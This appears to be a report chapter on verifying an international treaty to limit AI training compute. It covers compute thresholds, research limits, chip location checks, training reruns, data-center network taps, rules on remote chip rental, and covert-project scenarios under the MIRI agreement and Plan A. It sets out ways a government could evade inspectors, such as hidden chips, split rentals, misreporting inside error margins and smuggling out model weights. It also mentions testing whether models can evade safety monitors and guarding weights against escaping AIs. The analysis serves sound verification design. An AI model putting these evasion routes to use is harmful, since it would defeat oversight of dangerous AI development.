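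Financial auditors could investigate organizations that seem to be splitting large hardware purchases into small ones, much as banks look for customers who split up cash deposits to avoid reporting rules. Rahman thinks purchases on this scale are easy to detect when private companies in market economies make them, but that leaves out the harder case of a government buying through its own agencies.

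Rahman also rejects capping internet speeds, because it would place an extreme burden on everyone else, and monitoring internet traffic, because it would probably not work. All of these ratings are Rahman's judgments, since nobody has tried the measures against a real evader.

### Lowering the threshold

Governments could keep lowering the threshold as efficiency improves. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, each tenfold cut, such as from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, offsets about 15 months of progress. At threefold a year, each cut offsets about 25 months.

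Each cut to the limit also covers more people who have done nothing dangerous. The draft treaty's limit for unregistered clusters is 16 H100s, or two servers, which a university department or small company might own. Sixteen H100s would take almost five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so hardly any of these owners could break the ban alone. They would have to register and accept monitoring because someone else might combine many such clusters.

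Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". As the threshold falls, monitoring costs more because inspectors have more declared sites to cover. Control over chip factories also weakens eventually. Nobody can build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, but a secret factory could become feasible if simpler chips were good enough for a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to be easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

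The analysis excludes consumer graphics cards. If the threshold fell far enough for those cards to matter, inspectors would have to inspect people's homes, and few governments would sign a treaty that allowed it.

### Measuring capability instead

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes basing shared safety standards on pretraining loss. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Loss falls with better algorithms as well as more compute, so this limit would not weaken over time the way a FLOP limit does.

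But a cap on loss would miss most of what reinforcement learning adds. It would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Developers could also game it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would do badly at predicting ordinary text, so it would appear weaker than it was. They still consider a loss limit better than nothing.

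Kaplan would rather test models after all their training is finished. The tests would produce a general capability score, show whether a model can evade safety monitors, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. These results are closer to what governments worry about, but testers can examine a model only once it exists, and they would never see one trained in secret.

Such testing is highly intrusive because testers need access to unreleased models. Kaplan proposes placing outside auditors inside the labs. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. A company may accept this from evaluators it trusts, but a government would be much less willing to give such access to a rival's inspectors, who would learn how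 capable its best models were and perhaps how they were made.

### Limits on research

Restricting research would slow the efficiency gains that erode a fixed limit. After corresponding with the people who wrote the draft treaty, Rahman assumes that its restrictions would hold these gains to 50% a year. The fall from 29,000 chips to 800 would then take almost nine years instead of two. The 50% is a guess, but if it is roughly right, no other response would delay the fall as long.

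Much of this research needs very little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers produced about half of those innovations with less than eight H100e, which is a single server. No known method could find every such server in the world. Scale dependence helps the verifier because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster to find out which are worth using.

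The number of people to watch is also limited. The paper puts the researchers who matter for frontier AI at perhaps tens of thousands, and guesses that making the work illegal would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. It catalogs 28 mechanisms for checking compliance:

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Who bears the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblower channels, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations | Researchers, officials and anyone under suspicion |
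| Declared high-risk organizations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, monitoring software on work devices, review of papers before publication | Employees of AI companies, and chip designers and manufacturers |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training methods and data, monitoring what people ask models to do, allowing only approved models | Data center customers, including ordinary chatbot users |
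| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Keeping algorithms, data and AI systems that can do AI research from spreading | Developers and anyone who publishes research |

Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. One is for world leaders to declare publicly that taking part in a covert project is a serious offense, even under orders.

AI review of code might intrude least on company secrets, because the AI could report violations without showing the code to human inspectors. But inspectors would have to be sure that the AI had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, is a good precedent for resident auditors. Those inspectors work for the plant's own government, though, which makes them easier to accept.

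The precedent for international searches is weaker. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

AI systems may soon do most AI research, which would change whom inspectors need to watch. An AI system is far easier to copy and hide than a team of scientists, but putting it under constant surveillance raises fewer legal and moral objections than doing the same to a person.

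Governments would also have to define the research they were restricting. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a definition for limiting how much compute AI companies use to make models more capable. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities work. They treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which is reasonable when the limit applies to a company's total compute use. A treaty could not safely ignore such activities if half of all innovations can start on one server.

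In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe the records such a limit would require. Companies would log every job on their chips, and the example entries list the user, the model, the data and the chip-hours. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. They argue that basic logging would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, a company with a million H100e could misreport the work of 60,000 of them, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in five days.

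## Engineering tests: checking where chips are and what they run

Engineers are working on equipment that would let a verifier check chips from a distance. Several groups have tried location checks on real hardware. Checking what a chip runs is much harder, and some of the 2026 work below is still only proposed.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

A location check works because no signal can travel faster than light. The verifier sets up landmark servers in known places. A landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the landmark times the reply. The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number stops anyone from preparing the answer in advance.

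Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km. It is probably much closer, because cables take detours and machines need time to respond. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier who could not rule out a radio link would allow 1,500 km.

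Suppose a chip is meant to be in Seoul. Beijing is about 950 km away, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Seoul doesn't rule out Beijing. A 4-millisecond reply would rule out Beijing and almost all of the rest of mainland China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how a verifier can combine delays from several landmarks to narrow down the chip's location. Satellites could also carry the signals, but owners would probably have to install antennas.

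In a trial on a cloud computer, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used measured delays to test the true data center location and 11 false ones around the world. The delays were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones, but one true site is too few to estimate an error rate. One of the 169 measuring stations reported an impossibly fast reply because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. A verifier would therefore have to check the stations' locations itself.

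*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, mentions a demonstration on Nvidia's H100s. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built its own version, optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. The software helps a company keep track of its own chips, but a smuggler would not install it.

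Avellar and Grunewald compare signal delay with other ways to check location:

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Low | People can forge documents |
| Remote video inspection | Medium | Moderate, mostly during setup | The host can stage the scene or generate it with AI |
| On-site inspection | High | High | Takes a lot of labor and money |
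| Asking the owner to send back randomly chosen chips | High | Moderate | Nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls |
| Signal delay | High | Low | Shows little while chips are in transit or storage |

These ratings are for export controls, and Avellar and Grunewald consider a method useful if it makes evasion more expensive. That standard is reasonable for smugglers, who want to make a profit, but a government hiding chips to evade a treaty might readily pay the extra cost.

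### What a location check cannot tell

A location check can't locate chips that don't respond. Suppose Arden reports that 2% of its 100,000 declared chips are offline in a given month because they are broken, boxed or awaiting installation. If those 2,000 chips were really running together somewhere else, they could reach the treaty ceiling of 10^25 FLOP in less than five months. The verifier would need a list of every chip, a rule that each must respond regularly, and inspectors to examine those that don't. If servers were diverted from a warehouse before installation, the only sign would again be that their chips didn't respond.

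This test is unlikely to catch Arden's contractor, because its 6,000 chips are not on any list. Signal delay is also too coarse to distinguish between two buildings in the same town, so it would be better at detecting chips that have left the country than at finding a secret site inside it.

The signature identifies a key, so the test relies on the hardware that protects that key. If someone extracted the key, another machine could sign in place of the missing chip. Some research, including *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), aims to recognize the chip itself. Asking for the physical chip back avoids the problem and also works for older chips that cannot sign, but it takes the chip out of service.

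Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip or what it is running. Arden's chatbot cluster would pass every time, even while Arden used it for a secret training run.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require security checks on exported AI chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill. The House bill now includes the Chip Security Act and two related measures, and Bloomberg expects Congress to pass the controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

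The other two measures restrict sales. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. A separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay people who report illegal exports. It passed the Senate unanimously in May, according to Senator Warner's office (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026).

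The House versions of the Chip Security Act are looser than the tracking requirement that news reports often describe. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, certifications by American companies that their chips are all accounted for, signal-delay checks, and other methods that the Commerce Department could choose. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-lawyer, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that any one of these would be enough under the March 2026 version. If the final law keeps this wording, the Commerce Department could satisfy it without any chip reporting its location. The March version also calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so an owner might have time to prepare.

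The same version gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, which would then cover chip exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. So it seems to leave out chips already installed abroad, unless they change hands or move again.

The industry seems to give different answers in public and in private about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not comment. The demonstrations on H100s make Foster's account plausible for the basic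 measurement, but running it reliably on millions of chips whose owners may not cooperate is harder.

### Rerunning a training run

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early and influential way to check what chips run. Chips would occasionally log a fingerprint of the model weights in their memory. Inspectors would later read the logs from a sample of chips. The developer would then have to identify the training run each fingerprint came from and prove that the run had happened as described.

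That proof works roughly as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, called a checkpoint. It also saves the code, the data and the random numbers used between checkpoints. It sends the verifier a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record but does not reveal what is in it.
2. After the run, the verifier picks some segments at random. The developer has already sent the hashes, so it cannot rewrite those segments without being caught.
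3. A computer that both sides trust loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment and repeats the training.
4. The verifier compares the result with the next checkpoint.

As with serial numbers, a small sample is often enough. If 1% of the segments are false, rerunning 300 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one false one. For a run with 100,000 segments, this takes only 0.3% of the original compute.

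The comparison in the last step may not show an exact match even when the developer is honest, because two chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. If the verifier allows too little difference, it will accuse honest developers, and if it allows too much, a developer can hide something in the margin. A wider margin also makes it harder to recognize code and data designed to pass a partial rerun, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

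Researchers have made more progress with inference. In *DiFR*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) reran a model's answers with the same random numbers and compared the tokens, which are words or word fragments. They report that 300 tokens were enough to tell the original model from a compressed copy almost every time. This would help a verifier confirm that a chatbot cluster was running the declared model. Small errors are more likely to build up in a long training run, because each step starts from the result of the one before.

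### Accounting for every chip-hour

Rerunning declared work can show that the declaration is true, but not that it is complete. If a verifier reran every answer in the log of Arden's 20,000-chip chatbot cluster, all of them would match, even though a quarter of the cluster's time goes to a secret training run.

To find the secret run, the verifier has to account for all of the cluster's chip-hours. In a 30-day month the cluster has 14.4 million, and the chatbot uses 10.8 million, so Arden has to explain the other 3.6 million. If it says the chips were idle, a power meter can show otherwise, because busy chips draw much more power. Arden could instead claim that the chatbot needed all 14.4 million because its software is inefficient. Power use would fit that claim, so the verifier has to work out how quickly the same chips could have done the declared work.

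Baker and colleagues call this workload modeling, and in 2025 they still listed it as an open problem. They also had yet to find or design suitable sensors. Accuracy matters more as clusters grow. If the verifier's estimate could be off by 5%, a 20,000-chip cluster could hide the work of 1,000 chips, which would need more than nine months to reach 10^25 FLOP. A 100,000-chip cluster could hide the work of 5,000 chips, which would need 58 days.

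Identifying training from how chips are used would be simpler than rerunning the work, but Scher and Thiergart doubt it would work well between governments. Training uses thousands of chips for a long time, so a cloud company might notice it by its size. But a government that controls all the customers can split a large job into small ones that don't look suspicious. The traffic inside a server may not help either, since both training and inference divide work among neighboring chips.

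Another approach is to make hidden work harder to sustain. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft posted for criticism, includes wiping chips' memory among its defenses. A secret training run would presumably lose its progress at each wipe unless the operator saved a copy elsewhere, so the verifier would have to monitor storage too.

### Recording everything that leaves the building

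A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes in detail how to tap every cable between a data center and the outside world. The tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stores the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes, and the operator must bring the matching data to a secure facility, where a computer reruns the work and reports whether the work complied.

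Each side can watch the other's equipment. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light in two, lets the operator see everything the tap sends to the verifier. The tap also rewrites parts of the outgoing data that could carry a hidden message, such as arbitrary numbers in packet headers, and evens out the timing of the packets.

The design is meant to work for clusters of 100,000 chips or more. Its designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. Nobody has published measurements from such a device, so its speed and error rate in practice are unknown.

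These taps are meant to keep the results of a hidden training run from getting out, but they do not directly stop the run. That would seriously hinder a government that wanted to use the model elsewhere, but less so if it could do the work it wanted inside the building. The designers say that additional taps on the cables between chips could capture the computation itself, and they plan to describe those separately.

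According to the paper, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of the records, however much traffic there is. The arithmetic is right, but with more traffic, an operator can smuggle out the same amount of data by misreporting a smaller share of the records. Suppose an operator smuggled out a hidden one-terabyte model using one record in 100,000 on a full 100-gigabit link. That would take about three months, and a verifier making 3,200 checks a day would have a 95% chance of noticing in that time. With ten such links and the same share of records, the copying would take nine days, and the chance would fall to about 25%. The verifier would have to increase the number of checks along with the traffic.

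### A building that the other side owns

Both designs assume the hardest case, in which a government and all its companies cooperate to deceive the verifier. The government owns the building, employs the staff and can take apart its own copy of the monitoring equipment in a laboratory.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that such a government is still easier to stop than an open attacker, because it has to stay hidden. It can practice on copies as often as it likes, but a single mistake on the real system could expose it. It would also have to make the monitors produce convincing false hashes, because the verifier would notice missing hashes if the monitors were switched off. This is a good argument as long as other governments punish the violations they discover.

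All of this depends on physical security. The draft calls for continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, the cables to the taps, who enters the building and which devices they touch, and for sensors to detect unexpected radio or sound signals. Inspectors would check other parts at random. Without these measures, staff could run an extra cable or carry a model out on a disk, and the taps would not record it. Monitoring a building this closely takes far more access than counting its chips. The host could still lock the inspectors out, but everyone would know.

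China would have good reason to doubt the security features in an American chip, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese one. The tap paper cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance that a chip is free of flaws deliberately inserted by a highly capable adversary. Nobody can repair such flaws after the chip is installed. The newer designs avoid the problem by having each side check results on its own simple devices, but that means more equipment to build and guard.

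#### Secrets and false alarms

Hashes protect secrets well, but somebody eventually has to examine the data behind them. Both designs do this in a sealed facility that releases only an agreed answer, such as whether the work complied. The operator has to trust that nothing else gets out, and has to keep its records for as long as the agreement requires. The tap paper puts the packaging around each chatbot token at about 200 bytes, so a cluster that sends out ten million tokens a second would have to store more than 170 terabytes a day. A large cloud company could manage that volume, but the archive would be a target for spies because it would contain customers' conversations and business secrets.

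The system would also raise false alarms. Under the working draft, a verifier would screen millions of workloads a day. If one honest workload in a million failed the check, there would be several false alarms a day. An honest workload could fail because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory or because software misjudged an unusual case. The draft calls for extensive testing to learn what typical errors look like, and for an agreed series of further disclosures that ends in a finding of error or malice. Unlike the testing, getting two rival governments to accept a finding of malice is not an engineering task.

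#### Older chips and installation time

Replacing every chip in use would take years, so the working draft requires equipment that crews can add to existing data centers. Network taps qualify because they connect to cables and don't depend on features inside the chip, so they are useful for older chips, though only at declared sites.

The draft's author thinks governments and companies will only accept a retrofit that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a 10-megawatt data center with about $250 million worth of servers and networking, that means less than $25 million, and ideally less than $2.5 million. The author also wants deployment to take weeks or months. These are goals, and nobody has shown that a working system can meet them.

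Installing the equipment everywhere could take longer than building the first unit. If a crew needed a month at each site, 50 crews would take 20 months to equip 1,000 data centers. Until they finished, a government could move secret work to sites that weren't yet equipped, unless inspectors had some cruder way to monitor them.

### Rented chips

Chips can pass every location check at their declared building while a developer in another country rents them over the internet. Jensen Huang told senators on December 3 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*).

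On November 19, 2026, the United States restricted such rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or certain other countries.

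The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s, which would need just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. The limit is therefore strict for any one data center, and the rule adds together data centers linked to work as a unit.

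To comply, a cloud provider has to know several things about its customers:

- where each customer has its headquarters, and where its ultimate parent does
- how much compute the customers covered by the rule use in total, across all linked sites
- whether any of this has changed since the chips arrived, because a permitted use can later become one that needs a license

Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the agency's existing guidance requires exporters to inquire when there are warning signs and forbids them from deliberately avoiding the answers, so a provider can't protect itself by asking no questions.

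Corporate records are a weak basis for verification. A customer may be a front company with a respectable parent, or may resell its capacity to someone else. It could also rent just under 750 H100s from each of 14 providers and have more than 10,000 in total. Using them for one training run might make the data centers "linked" under the rule, but each provider would see only its own contract.

The rule also leaves out data centers in the United States. Rogelberg cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that these supply about 13% of the American AI compute that China uses remotely. Most of that goes to ByteDance, which the center expects to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. If these chips are comparable to B200s, 60,000 of them could reach 10^25 FLOP in less than two days. Some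 may not be used to develop AI, since ByteDance still owns part of TikTok's American business. Chinese companies probably prefer to rent elsewhere, because American intelligence agencies can collect more inside the United States.

Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting depends on a company's willingness to report a paying customer. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors also check how much capacity cloud companies have assigned to each customer, which they rate as moderately effective and fairly intrusive. An auditor could find a customer with far more compute than its business seems to need this way, but would still have to find out what the customer was using the compute for.

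A treaty would have to specify which country's limit rented chips count toward. If they counted only toward the host country's limit, a government could stay under its own limit by renting chips abroad. If they counted toward the user's country's limit, inspectors would need customer records from every large cloud company, including those in countries that had not signed.

Renting gives the verifier one advantage over smuggling, because the provider still controls the hardware. If the provider learns of a violation before the customer has downloaded the finished model, it can cut the customer off within minutes.

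## Scenario models: what a hidden project could achieve under a treaty

Inspectors would never find every chip, so a treaty's drafters have to decide how much compute could stay hidden without making the treaty fail. That depends on what a covert project could build, how long it would take, and how capable everyone else's legal AI would be by then. Two groups have worked through these questions and recommend nearly opposite treaties. One would stop almost all large training runs, while the other would let data center construction continue and have the data centers inspected. Both groups want a treaty, and many of their numbers are guesses.

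### The MIRI agreement

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for any run between 10^22 FLOP and the ceiling, and could do smaller runs freely.

The United States and China would lead the agreement and check each other independently. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips using sales records, mandatory reporting, power use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Owners would then have to move any group of more than 16 H100e into a monitored building, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The chips could keep running existing models there. Inspectors would compare the code for monitored training runs with a list of approved methods, which would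 make it hard to test new algorithms at that scale on declared chips. Members would also keep chips and chipmaking equipment from countries outside the agreement, and could respond to a covert project with anything from sanctions to force.

These limits are very low. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models anyone can download, took about four and five times as much compute to train as the ceiling allows. The chip limit is sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A company with three eight-chip servers would exceed it and could no longer keep them together in its own office. If just 1% of the 20 million H100e in the world at the end of 2025 were in three-server clusters, inspectors would have more than 8,000 clusters to deal with.

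Even so, the limit on clusters would not stop the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster from doing a run that requires approval without asking for it. Sixteen H100s are far too slow to reach the ceiling, but at 40% of full speed they would reach 10^22 FLOP in only 18 days. Such a run is probably too small to be dangerous by itself, but it could test an algorithm for a larger covert project.

One member of the MIRI team guesses that chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring. In a single cluster, the equivalent of 10,000 H100s could reach the treaty's compute ceiling in three days, and 500,000 could reach it in 83 minutes. Over a year, even the smaller stock could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 120 times the ceiling.

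So the FLOP ceiling would do little to hold back a covert project that already had its chips. The agreement's restrictions on research, the risk of discovery, and wear on hard-to-replace chips would matter more. The agreement's drafters think it would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it.

They also acknowledge that it would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry, expose some sensitive information and end the American lead. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction and that even a 10% chance is too high. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller would find the same limits hard to justify.

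### Plan A

*AI 2040* describes the other approach. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, published it in July 2026. The group calls this approach Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains the deal in his blog post *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through customer records, and move nearly all of them to data centers that both sides audit. Companies keep training models there, up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

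Developers would have to publish their algorithms but keep model weights secret. The AI Futures Project expects this to slow research, because companies would have less reason to pay for discoveries that competitors get for free. Regulators would also have to restrain algorithmic progress directly. Most of the improvement in AI would then come from adding chips, which inspectors can count.

| | MIRI agreement | Plan A |
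|---|---|---|
| Permitted training | Up to 10^24 FLOP | Up to a capability ceiling that rises over time |
| Chips under monitoring | Groups of more than 16 H100e, and new production | Nearly all AI chips, in jointly audited data centers |
| Algorithms | Limits on research that advances AI | Compulsory publication, with regulators slowing progress |
| Main exposure to cheating | Hidden chips, small legal clusters and secret research | Hidden chips running published algorithms, and legal data centers that a government could seize |
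| Intended duration | Decades if necessary | About ten years |

The intended durations differ partly because Alexander expects any deal to break down eventually. A decades-long treaty also gives a covert project more time, so Plan A is meant to finish its safety work before the deal breaks down or a covert project succeeds.

### The covert-project model

Plan A's supplement on covert projects assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out Plan A's policies. It estimates that China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. If the remaining 20% is split evenly above and below that range, there is a one-in-ten chance that China could obtain more than 1.4%.

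The estimate is less reassuring, or at least harder to interpret, because it refers to "unambiguous evidence." The United States might have strong suspicions about a project of this size and still lack the proof to justify a response.

In the branch of the scenario that follows such a project, China hides about 500,000 H100e. The world had 200 million at the start of 2029, so the hidden share is

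500,000 ÷ 200,000,000 = 0.25%

About half of the 200 million were doing AI research and development. Compared with those alone, the covert project has 0.5% as many chips.

Other figures for Plan A give a larger hidden stock. In one discussion of the scenario, a reader cited a median of 1.5 million H100e, or 0.75% of the 200 million, and a member of the team replied that this figure did not account for detection. Alexander writes that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, but it is unclear what the other 1.5% is a share of. It would be 3 million H100e if it is a share of the world's chips, or 375,000 if it is a share of China's and China has an eighth of the world's compute, as ChinaTalk estimates it does now.

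Alexander reports that a covert project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. One reader took the branch to mean that the Chinese project reaches the level of top human experts in about 2043 and superintelligence in 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years for what seemed to be one year of work. AI Futures Project answered that compute drives progress and the Chinese project has very little of it.

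### Testing the ten-year delay

A rough calculation shows what this answer depends on. Suppose a leading lab is one year from superintelligence when the deal starts, since the scenario puts superintelligence in 2031 if the race continues. A covert project with R times less compute would need

years needed = (years left for the leading lab) × R^a

The exponent *a* measures how strongly progress depends on compute. If *a* is 1, a project with a tenth of the compute makes a tenth of the progress. If *a* is 0.5, it makes about a third.

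A reply in the discussion of Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says that a secret project would have about 30 times less compute than leading labs had before the deal. If that refers to 500,000 hidden chips, a leading lab had 15 million. The table uses this figure for each possible hidden stock:

| Hidden H100e | Share of 200 million | Years needed if a = 0.5 | If a = 0.7 | If a = 1 |
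|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 21 | 75 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 5.5 | 11 | 30 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The AI Futures Project uses a more detailed model, so these numbers only show how sensitive the result is to the assumptions. With 500,000 chips, a delay of more than a decade is plausible if progress depends heavily on compute. With 1.5 million, the delay reaches ten years only under the most favorable assumption. At the top of the supplement's interval, the hidden project needs only two to five years.

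#### When the deal starts

Each figure in the table is proportional to the amount of work left at the start. If a leading lab were six months from superintelligence instead of a year, the covert project would need half as long. The AI Futures Project agrees that covert projects are much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has started to speed up its own development.

The scenario's deal takes effect in 2030, which may be too late. On November 10, 2026, AI Futures Project updated its forecasts in *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do AI research and progress accelerates rapidly. If the new forecast is right, the deal would come well after the explosion.

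If the treaty started earlier, the covert project would have more work left. It would also have fewer chips to hide, since 0.1% to 1.4% of the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 is 20,000 to 280,000. But leading labs were smaller then too, so the hidden share matters more than the number of chips.

#### Leaked algorithms

Under Plan A, developers would have to publish their new algorithms, so a covert project could read nearly all of them and use the efficiency gains to gradually make up for its lack of chips. If efficiency improved by 50% a year, the project could make up a 30-fold disadvantage in about eight years, and could then do what a leading lab could do when the deal began. If efficiency tripled each year, this would take about three years.

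The disadvantage would last ten years only if gains stayed below about 40% a year. Rahman assumed 50% under the MIRI agreement, which restricts research much more tightly than Plan A does. The AI Futures Project may be right that publication discourages investment, but its model depends on an extraordinary slowdown from the sixfold yearly gains estimated in 2025. Some of the published algorithms might work well only on clusters larger than the covert project's, which would support the model.

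A sudden breakthrough could matter more than gradual gains. Someone in the same discussion asked about a hidden project that develops a more brain-like design. According to the reply, the base rate is low for huge improvements that work with far less compute than leading labs use, but they would be a bigger worry if Plan A greatly increased the resources devoted to finding them. This is reasonable, although ten years of work by millions of expert-level AIs might increase those resources a lot, unless regulators kept the AIs away from such research.

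#### Stolen models

Stealing a model could save a covert project far more time than reading about algorithms. On one reading of the branch, the project takes until 2043 to build an AI at the level of top human experts, then about one more year to reach superintelligence. Legal developers have expert-level AIs by the mid-2030s. If China stole one in 2036 and also needed about a year from there, it would reach superintelligence in 2037.

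Plan A therefore depends on protecting model weights. Alexander describes data centers where guards search people for storage devices and outgoing bandwidth is so low that copying the weights over the network would take decades. These precautions might work against outsiders and escaping AIs. They are less reliable if the government hosting the data center wants to steal the model, though the other side's auditors would be watching.

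Under the MIRI agreement, a covert project would find less worth stealing. Everyone could keep using existing models, but nobody could legally train a much stronger one, so the project would have to make the improvements itself.

#### Chips hidden before the deal

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, which is more than the whole stock in the scenario's covert branch. It is also about 3% of the world's compute at the time, twice the upper end of the supplement's interval. If smugglers kept taking 3% until the world had 200 million H100e, China would have 6 million H100e of smuggled chips, and a covert project with all of them might need only two or three years.

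That is close to a worst case, because private buyers own the smuggled chips and the Chinese government would have to collect them secretly. A government that signed a deal might instead help inspectors find some of them. By 2029, the chips smuggled through 2025 would make up only about 0.3% of the world's stock, and many would be getting old.

One critic in the discussion of Plan A thought most chips break after about five years, which would badly hurt a ten-year project that couldn't buy replacements. A member of the MIRI team also expects hidden stocks to shrink, but knows of no good estimate of how fast. If 10% of chips failed each year, a stock of 500,000 would shrink to about 174,000 after ten years. Operators could reduce the failure rate by running the chips more gently, but that would also slow the project.

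#### Detection during a slow project

The longer a hidden project takes, the more likely it is to make a mistake that exposes it. If the chance of exposure were 10% each year, it would be 65% over ten years but only 27% over three. Having fewer hidden chips therefore helps the verifier both by slowing the project and by giving inspectors more time to find it.

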